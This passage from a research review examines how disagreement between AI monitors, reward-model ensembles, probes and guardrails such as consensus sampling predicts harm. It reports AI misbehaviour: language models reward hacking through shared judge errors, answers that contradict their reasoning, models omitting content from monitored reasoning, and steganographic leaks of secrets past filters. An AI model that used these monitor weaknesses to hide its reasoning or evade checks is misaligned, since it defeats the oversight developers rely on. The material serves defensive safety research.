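Disagreement predicted errors best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as translation and factual questions. It predicted them badly on summarisation, because two good summaries can differ a lot. The same problem would affect a developer who compares an agent's next step with what another model would do. There are many harmless ways to fix a bug, and most differences between them would cause false alarms. Monitors that check one narrow question, such as whether a command deletes data, avoid this problem.

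Comparing several runs of one model costs less than buying access to others. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) describes a method that compares several reasoning paths from the same model. Across five models and three benchmarks, it reports error rates of 40–70% when few paths agreed and generally below 15% when all did. But a model whose answer keeps changing is usually unsure of it, so measuring its confidence might flag the same questions.

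*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested for that overlap by comparing copies of a small model stored at different numerical precisions. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, adding the copies' disagreement to a confidence-based predictor raised the AUROC by only 0.008. The disagreement added little because it closely tracked the model's own uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two versions of the same monitor at different precisions would probably have the same limitation.

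Disagreement sometimes means that a question has no settled answer. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studied an inexpensive content-moderation model that predicted the majority verdict of human raters about as well as most frontier models did. The model's confidence had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how much the raters disagreed, and it was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that they disagreed about. When the researchers broke the question into smaller ones, the variation among the model's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' disagreement. A developer who treats every disagreement among monitors as an error will misread cases like these, in which the written policy needs clarifying.

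### Reward models and errors that training finds

The experiments so far used ordinary questions that nobody had chosen to fool the models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its replies. This training is closer to an attack, because the language model may learn to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence, since a reply that fools one might not fool the others.

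*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), an early study, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Even so, all the members made some of the same errors, and the language model exploited them.

A more recent experiment had the same outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated a language model's solutions to GSM8K problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

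Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement may give no warning of this. Suppose each of J judges gives a reply its true quality plus an error, and the error has a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is particular to each judge. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

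The shared part of the error appears only in the first formula, so it does not affect disagreement. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has a total error variance of 1.1. In the first panel, 1.0 of this variance is shared and 0.1 is individual. The expected disagreement is 0.08, and the variance of the average error is 1.02. In the second panel, all the error is individual. The expected disagreement is eleven times as high, at 0.88, but the panel's average is much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.22.

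Selecting replies for high scores makes shared errors worse. Afrin and Shihab analyze a model that generates K replies and keeps the one with the highest average score across judges. They prove that, under their assumptions about the errors and if the judges have no constant bias, the score overstates the reply's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v limits the spread of the average error. For 32 replies, this bound is about 2.6 standard deviations. Averaging reduces the part of v that comes from individual errors, but not the part that comes from shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce reward hacking, but that models built from the same base may have correlated errors that the ensemble cannot remove.

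Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test in which five real judges chose among a very weak model's 32 attempts at each GSM8K problem. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct choice by about 3 percentage points and reduced the overstatement. They tried several other ways to combine the scores, including one that penalised uncertainty, but none was measurably better than a plain average. With only 120 test problems, they could easily have missed a small benefit. They also cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to decide which examples people should label next. This worked no better than choosing examples at random.

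The same risk arises if a developer trains an agent to avoid triggering its monitors. The training rewards any action that no monitor flags, including harmful ones. The developer would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the agent had become safer. An attacker who can try many prompts against the same monitors similarly selects for prompts that none of them flag.

### Networks that report their own ignorance

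Running several models is expensive, so some researchers train a single network to report how much evidence it has. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced a widely used version in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). For K possible answers, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each answer, which is zero or more. These amounts become Dempster–Shafer masses:

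belief in answer k = eₖ / S,

mass on "don't know" = K / S,

where S is the total evidence plus K. With two answers, evidence of 18 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe" gives 0.9 to "harmful" and 0.1 to "don't know". Evidence of 9 for each gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. With no evidence at all, the whole mass goes to "don't know". A single run of the network would therefore separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

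The difficulty is that each training example includes the right answer but not how much evidence the network should report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2022 that common training objectives of this kind do not reward a network for representing its own lack of knowledge faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that, for a wide class of these methods, the reported lack of knowledge does not disappear even with unlimited training data, and its size depends on a setting that the developer chooses. They conclude that the networks can still perform well at some tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not because the networks measure uncertainty correctly.

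This makes such networks less suitable as sources for Dempster's rule. If two developers choose different settings, the network that outputs more evidence will have more influence on the result, even if both were trained on the same data. A developer can still use the mass on "don't know" to flag unfamiliar inputs, after testing it on inputs known to be unfamiliar, but should treat it as a score rather than a quantity of evidence.

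### Probes against monitors that read text

A probe uses a model's activations and a judge uses its text, so disagreement between them might reveal something missing from the text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the main experiment on this. The researchers gave harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models, and monitors predicted from the reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal or a harmful reply. The probe was a linear classifier that used the activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning.

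The table gives F1 scores for one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the monitor predicted. A perfect monitor scores 100.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the known rate of refusals | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for this task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
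| Each benchmark's own harm classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The probe also had the highest F1 on the other models tested. With 100 training examples, it beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students on a smaller set of 60 cases. The students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. On a different measure, which covers all possible thresholds, a harm classifier that read the text one paragraph at a time beat the probe on two of the five models, slightly on one and clearly on the other.

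Chan and colleagues attribute the probe's lead to cases where the model's reasoning contradicts its answer. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions in its answer. They report many such cases, and many of the reverse, but do not calculate how much of the lead these cases explain.

The experiment compares the monitors' accuracy but does not test whether disagreement between them predicts harm. However, the more accurate monitor must be right in most disagreements, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right. If a probe is right on 80% of cases and a judge on 70%, and they disagree on 30%, the probe is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. A developer with these monitors should usually accept the probe's verdict, but with some doubt when the judge's verdict differs.

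A probe may outperform a monitor that reads a model's reasoning because the monitor misses information in the text, not only because the model's reasoning is hidden. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning, such as predicting when it will stop or detecting the effect of an intervention. On six of the nine, probes or simple classifiers that count words beat monitors based on GPT-5.2. The word-counting classifiers read the same text as GPT-5.2, so when they do better, the text must contain information that GPT-5.2 fails to use.

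The clearest case was predicting whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. On material unlike their training data, the probes had AUROCs above 0.90, while the GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than guessing. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, but the monitors answered "yes" 93–100% of the time. Disagreement between a probe and a monitor on this task would mainly have reflected the monitor's bias toward "yes". Ivanova and colleagues caution that a better prompt or model might close the gap. The probes and word counters also had an advantage because they were trained on each task.

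Two probes can disagree about the same activations because they summarise them differently. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues ran a probe at every token of the reasoning and studied how its score changed. Using the highest value across tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.95, while using the average or the last token was close to guessing. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. A design that uses the highest-scoring token worked better because a long harmless passage could no longer dilute a short harmful one. The last-token results are not fully consistent with those of Chan and colleagues, whose probe succeeded with activations from the end of a sentence. Developers should therefore test how to summarise activations for each use.

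A probe that scores a run early may also disagree with a judge that reads the complete text simply because the run was unfinished when the probe scored it. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the probe's F1 score rose from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 after all of it.

Probes are not always better monitors than language-model classifiers. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe mainly on long agent sessions, then tested it on isolated harmful requests from a security benchmark. The probe had the highest estimated AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, but three language-model classifiers did better at false-alarm rates below 10%, where a developer would normally operate. In that setting, it would be a mistake to trust the probe every time it disagreed with a classifier.

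### What triggers the second monitor in deployed systems

Developers who combine a low-compute monitor with a high-compute one usually run the high-compute monitor only on selected cases. They could run both on every case and act on disagreement, but that would use much more compute. The published designs from Google and Anthropic instead select cases by the low-compute monitor's score.

The two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues at Google describe consults Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's score is uncertain. Consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Another setting had a lower test loss than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers report that their findings informed the probes in Google's Gemini products, but they present the cascade itself as an experimental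 result.

Anthropic's designs, such as its two-stage action classifier, escalate cases that get a high score. For jailbreaks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes lightweight classifiers that screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute.

With a high-score trigger, the system records only half of the possible disagreements. Suppose the developer in the example of 10,000 actions runs the second monitor only on the 590 actions that the first one flags. The second monitor will clear 475 of these, including 4.75 harmful ones. The first monitor clears another 475 actions that the second would have flagged, also including 4.75 harmful ones, but the second never checks them. If the system blocks only what both monitors flag, false alarms fall from 495 to about 25, and harmful actions stopped fall from 95 to about 90. Anthropic measured the same kind of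 trade-off when it added its second stage.

An uncertainty trigger has a different weakness. If the probe is confidently wrong, its score falls outside the two thresholds and the language model never checks the case. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparison with other models helped most when answers were confident, and they criticise earlier methods that skip the comparison for such answers. Their evidence comes from question answering, however. The Google cascade did well on its test sets, so most of the probe's extreme scores there were probably right. A developer could estimate how often such scores are wrong by also sending a small random sample of confident cases to the second monitor.

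### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the AI's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

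The tests suggest that this signal is weakening. Taylor and colleagues found in the institute's technical report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than they had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

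The same disagreement between monitors implies a different probability of harm as reasoning becomes less reliable. Suppose one of the two monitors in the running example reads actions and the other reads reasoning. As before, each flags 95% of the harmful cases it can detect and 5% of safe ones. But now some harmful actions leave no trace in the reasoning, and the reasoning monitor flags only 5% of those, the same rate as for safe cases. The table shows the probability of harm for each pair of reports.

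| Reports | All harmful actions leave a trace | Half leave a trace | None leave a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 78.5% | 66% | 16% |
| Only the action monitor flags | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| Only the reasoning monitor flags | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Neither flags | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

When the reasoning is reliable, a clean chain of thought offsets a flag on the action. If half of the harmful actions leave no trace in the chain of thought, a flagged action with clean reasoning is about nine times as likely to be harmful, because clean reasoning is then only weak evidence of safety. Agreement is also less reassuring, because an action that both monitors clear is about ten times as likely to be harmful as when the reasoning is reliable.

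A developer could hardly detect the change from the number of clashes, which rises only from 950 to about 990 in 10,000 actions, and nearly all of them are still false alarms. To find out which column applies, the developer has to run tests in which the model is known to have done something harmful, and count how often its reasoning contains any sign of it. This has to be repeated for each new model, because the rate measured on its predecessor may be too optimistic.

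## Algorithms that abstain or take the most cautious view

Most monitoring methods turn disagreement into a number and leave the response to the developer, but in two published designs, disagreement directly changes what the system does. Consensus sampling returns an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it, and otherwise abstains. The cautious-hypothesis rule blocks an action if a plausible theory of the situation predicts too much harm.

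### Consensus sampling

Some harms cannot be found by inspecting an output. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image (steganography), and cryptographers have proved that some of these messages cannot be detected from the image alone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses as evidence the probability that other models would have produced the same output. An image with a hidden message is far more probable under the model that hid the message than under ordinary models.

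Suppose two models independently give exactly the same answer to a prompt. Even if one of them is malicious, the other would have given that answer anyway, so returning it adds little risk. Exact matches are rare for long answers, so the algorithm compares probabilities instead. It needs to sample outputs from each of *k* models and compute the probability each model assigns to any output. Language models allow this because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

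The developer chooses *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. The developer also sets R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an output *y* from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives to *y*.
3. Return *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all *k*.
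4. If *y* is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, suppose three models can give the answers a, b or u, where u is unsafe, and the developer sets *s* = 2 and R = 5.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 75% |
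| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would return u 30% of the time. Consensus sampling never returns it, because two of the three models give it no probability. Each round has a 50% chance of ending with an accepted answer, so all five rounds fail 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. Otherwise the algorithm returns a or b, with equal probability.

### Why the guarantee holds

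Kalai and colleagues define a model's risk as its probability of producing an unsafe output. They prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the *s* safest models.

The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of drawing *y* is the average of the models' *k* probabilities for *y*. After multiplying by the chance of acceptance, the chance of drawing and accepting *y* is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. For any output, these add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of *s* models, including the *s* safest. Adding over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times that average.

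The argument works for any set of unsafe outputs, so the developer doesn't have to define "unsafe" in advance. Suppose models 1 and 2 each move 0.01 of their probability from b to u. The bound is then 5 × 0.01 = 5%, and the actual risk is about 1.9%.

The abstention rate follows from the same calculation. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so

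P(abstain) = (1 − Z)ᴿ.

Raising R makes abstention rarer but weakens the bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that any other method must either abstain more often or have a higher worst-case risk relative to some group of *s* models.

If most of the models are safe, the others can make the algorithm abstain only so often, and the limit depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for models 1 and 2. With three models and *s* = 2, Z is at least half the overlap, or 0.45 here, so the algorithm abstains at most 0.55⁵ = 5% of the time. Model 3 can reach that 5% limit by putting all its probability on u. Without a safe majority, the bound on risk still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to make the algorithm abstain every time.

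Setting *s* = 1 gives every model a veto, which leads to the problem in Zadeh's example. A tumour is the only diagnosis to which both doctors give any probability, so Z is 0.01. With a limit of R = 5 rounds, consensus sampling abstains 95% of the time and answers "tumour" the other 5%. The conflict shows up as an abstention only because the number of rounds is limited. With no limit, the algorithm would always answer "tumour", as Dempster's rule does.

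For two models and *s* = 1, the quantity 1 − Z is the largest difference between the probabilities the models give to any set of outputs. This is the same calculation as the second number in Liu's pair, applied to outputs instead of verdicts. Both numbers are zero when the reports are identical, but can be high when one source merely lacks evidence.

The guarantee also limits how much secret information a malicious model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm's output has the same distribution as the output of a simpler procedure, in which the safe models draw R candidates and the other models influence only which candidate is returned, or whether none is. A choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.6 bits for R = 5. But the leaks add up over repeated use. At that rate, a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits, could leak in 26 responses.

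### Experiments and the problem of overlap

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on random 64-bit strings. One safe source was uniform, and the other slightly favoured 1s over 0s. An unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 bits to spell a secret message. As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones. A safe source produces a given one-bit message half the time by chance, but a given 16-bit message only about once in 65,536 strings.

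The other test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious card number in each image. The altered images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an altered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

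These results confirm that the algorithm works as designed, but the test was easy, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The two safe sources were identical, and the third gave no probability to any image but its own, which makes Z about one half. The formula then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%. The observed rates are consistent with these, given how few prompts were tested.

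Separately trained models may overlap very little, especially on long texts. Suppose a reply involves 100 independent choices between two equally good wordings. One safe model picks the first wording 60% of the time and another picks it 40%. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice but only about 4% for the whole reply. If a malicious third model gives no probability to anything they write, consensus sampling with R = 5 abstains about 90% of the time. With 1,000 choices, the overlap is less than one in a billion. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a good model tends to follow the conventions already used in the text. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped little.

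They suggest several ways to increase overlap but have not tested them. Short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no verdict or a chemical formula, leave less room for harmless variation. For longer answers, a small trusted model could write the text using brief hints from larger models, which would then check the result. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), from related work on copyright, instead limits how far a capable but risky model may depart from a safe one at each token. These limits add up to a bound for the whole text. Unlike consensus sampling, this method requires the developer to know which model is safe.

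The method protects better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, than against jailbreaks that work on many models at once. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models. But if a jailbreak would get the same harmful answer from all the models, the algorithm returns that answer without abstaining.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling less useful. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same *R* rounds but never abstains. If every round fails, it shortlists up to *s* rejected candidates with the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

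This last step can select the output that the earlier rounds were designed to reject. In the example with answers a, b and u, the largest single probability is 0.6 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.9 for u. If at least four of the five rejected candidates are u, u makes the shortlist and wins. This happens about 1.1% of the time, whereas the original algorithm never returns u.

The bound on risk has an extra term for this step:

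risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is positive. But if Z is one in a billion, (1 − Z)ᴿ stays close to 1 for any practical R, and the bound then gives almost no protection. The new version is therefore least safe where the original would abstain most.

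Cui and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations, with models' output distributions based on those of three Qwen models. Their main measure is the "safe rate", the share of runs that return an answer from a safe model. An abstention lowers this rate even though it returns nothing harmful. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs that returned an answer from an unsafe model:

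| Result | Original, unsafe minority | Reliable, unsafe minority | Original, colluding models | Reliable, colluding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Abstained | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The new version answers far more often, but it also returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Some of those answers may be harmless, since an unsafe model can give an ordinary reply. The new version is still a poor choice for a developer who adopted consensus sampling because a harmful output would have serious consequences. Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise that flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or answer.

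### The cautious hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from predictions about what an output will do, which consensus sampling does not make. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories about the world fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule that member. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

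Because theories differ in plausibility, the rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability, meaning its plausibility given the data, by the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the action. The theory with the largest product is the cautious hypothesis. The rule rejects the action if the probability of harm under that theory alone exceeds a threshold C.

In the example of 10,000 actions, the first monitor flags an action and the second clears it, with a 5% prior chance that the second is stuck on "clear".

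| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second monitor is working | 93.9% | 1.0% | 0.0094 |
| The second monitor is stuck | 6.1% | 16.1% | 0.0099 |

The cautious hypothesis is that the monitor is stuck, so the rule uses a 16.1% probability of harm, compared with 1.9% for the ordinary Bayesian average. With a threshold of 10%, the cautious rule blocks the action, while the average would allow it. The cautious rule in effect ignores the second monitor's clearances, so it would block all 481 actions with this pair of reports, about nine of which are harmful.

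Unlike a pure worst-case rule, this one can disregard far-fetched theories. A theory with a plausibility of one in a million has a product of at most one in a million, which is smaller than the product for either theory in the table. But a small change in plausibility can change the result abruptly. If the prior chance of a stuck monitor were 4% instead of 5%, the working-monitor theory would have the larger product, and the estimated harm would drop from 16.1% to 1.0%.

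### When the cautious estimate is high enough

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the cautious estimate eventually stops being too low. The observations must be independent and come from the same source. The possible theories must form a finite or infinite list, and no two can make identical predictions about the observations. The true theory must be on the list, with a prior probability above zero.

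Under these conditions, the data eventually make the true theory more plausible than any other. From then on, the bound holds because any other theory the rule selects is less plausible than the true one but has at least as large a product, so it must predict at least as much harm.

The proof does not give a general figure for how much data is enough. With too little data, the estimate can be too low. For example, if the second monitor really is stuck but the developer gave this a prior probability of 4%, the rule estimates 1.0% when the correct figure is 16.1%.

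An agent's observations are usually not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plausibility of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of that plausibility to a stock price that is not expected to rise. The chance that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise buying the stock and waiting would be profitable on average.

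This method uses a set of theories to bound the probability of harm. It ranks theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a share α of the total plausibility of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set, an upper probability, is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

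For the stuck monitor, α = 0.1 would drop the theory that it is stuck, while α = 0.05 would keep it. But a 95% guarantee for a theory with a 5% prior requires α below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At that level, the set could include theories hundreds of times less plausible than the leading one, and any of them could lead the algorithm to reject the action.

### An experiment with exploding machines

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among a machine's ten levers, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, which the agent must infer from the rewards it gets. If any reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding levers are the most dangerous. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory.

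The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. One used the cautious hypothesis, another used the highest harm predicted by any plausible theory, and a third used the ordinary Bayesian average. The fourth was given the true theory, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve.

The results do not show a clear advantage for caution over averaging. With α close to 0, the guardrail based on a set of theories rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The cautious-hypothesis guardrail was about as conservative as the set-based one with a low α, although the game did not meet the conditions of its proof.

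The theoretical guarantee was also weak at practical settings. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it provides no assurance once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, the estimates were too low much less often than the guarantee allows, but with a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when C was 0.1. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. A threshold for single actions therefore doesn't limit the risk of a long task.

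Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The approach is also hard to put into practice. There are far too many possible theories of an AI system's behaviour to check each one, so a neural network would have to estimate how plausible they are and search for a cautious but plausible one. The agent might then learn to exploit that network's errors.

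Keeping several theories has one advantage over averaging them. Suppose one theory defines harm as what actually happens to people, and another defines it as whatever the logs record. While the logs are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so no data can distinguish them, and both stay in the set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the logs as harmful, the guardrail can reject even the first attempt, before there is any example to learn from.

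### Later work returns to the average

The same research group later proposed a larger system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high. It can also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, because probabilities conditioned on such a premise become unreliable.

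Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally define the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the organisation developing the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If the system predicts a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm, it returns no prediction.

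This guardrail uses the Bayesian average over theories instead of the most cautious theory. For the stuck monitor, it would use the 1.9% estimate. Disagreement among theories affects the decision only by changing the average, so a minority theory that predicts harm can be outweighed, as in the committee example.

The 2026 work instead addresses the risk that the predictor itself is misleading. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. They prove that

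P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof of this bound sorts possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. Adding up the bands gives the bound. The proof is simple given these two numbers, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

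They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is probably far too optimistic, because a single misunderstanding of what harms a vulnerable user could cause the same error in thousands of similar conversations.

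### What makes each design refuse

An older algorithm, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021), has features of both designs. It learns by imitating a demonstrator. It deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, takes each action with that reduced probability, and asks for help with the remaining probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarizes the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". Consensus sampling with R = 1 has the same form, since it returns each output with a probability equal to the average of its *s* smallest probabilities and abstains with the remaining probability.

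Consensus sampling and the cautious rule respond to different kinds of disagreement:

| | Consensus sampling | Cautious hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The probabilities that models give to the same output | The harm that theories predict from the same action |
| What has to be true | At least *s* models rarely produce unsafe outputs | The true theory is on the list and has enough prior weight |
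| What causes more refusals | Long outputs and models with different styles | Many plausible theories, a low α or a low threshold |

Consensus sampling can abstain when there is no reason to suspect harm. For example, it may abstain because two safe models word the same email differently. The cautious rule is not affected by such differences, or by disagreement about harm below its threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it allows an action when one theory predicts a 0.1% chance of harm and another predicts 2%. It can also refuse an action when the theories agree, such as when they all predict a 20% chance of harm.

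Neither design refuses when all the models, or all the theories on the list, share the same error. A developer therefore cannot confirm either design's main assumption just by watching it run.

The three algorithms also differ in whether they refuse less often over time. Cohen and Hutter prove that their imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer as it learns. The cautious rule should likewise reject fewer safe actions as data rule out false theories, provided those theories' predictions differ from what the developer observes. Consensus sampling doesn't learn from earlier prompts, so its chance of abstaining on a repeated prompt stays the same unless the developer changes the models or settings.

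## Should disagreement alone restrict what a model may do?

Consensus sampling and the cautious-hypothesis rule both calculate with probabilities before they refuse. A simpler policy would restrict a model whenever its monitors disagree, however likely or unlikely harm seems. The argument for this policy has three premises:

1. When two monitors give opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong.
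2. If a monitor is wrong, the developer cannot trust an estimate of risk that depends on it.
3. When the developer cannot trust the estimate, restricting a safe action costs less than allowing a harmful one.

If all three are true, the developer should restrict the model.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong estimates

If two monitors give opposite answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong. But a missing report doesn't contradict another monitor's report, and monitors that measure different things can differ and both be right. A developer who counted these cases as disagreements would restrict the model when no monitor was wrong.

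A real mistake by one monitor does not make the risk estimate untrustworthy. In the example of 10,000 actions, the two monitors disagree on 950, and one of them is wrong each time. The estimated 1% chance of harm is still exactly right for those actions, because the calculation already allows for each monitor's 5% error rate.

The total number of disagreements is a better reason for doubt. If the actions are independent, about 95% of batches of 10,000 should contain between 890 and 1,010 disagreements. A batch with 1,500 would show that something in the model is wrong, such as an error rate. The developer should then distrust the estimate for every action in the batch, including those on which the monitors agreed.

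### How costly a missed harm has to be

Whether restriction is the cheaper mistake depends on the probability of harm as well as on the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of allowing a harmful action and R the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting the action saves *p*H on average and costs (1 − *p*)R, so it pays when

H / R > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For the running example, this gives the following thresholds:

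| Evidence about the action | Probability of harm | Restricting pays if a missed harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag it | 78.5% | 0.27 needless restrictions |
| Only one monitor checks it, and flags it | 16.1% | 5.2 needless restrictions |
| The two monitors disagree | 1% | 99 needless restrictions |
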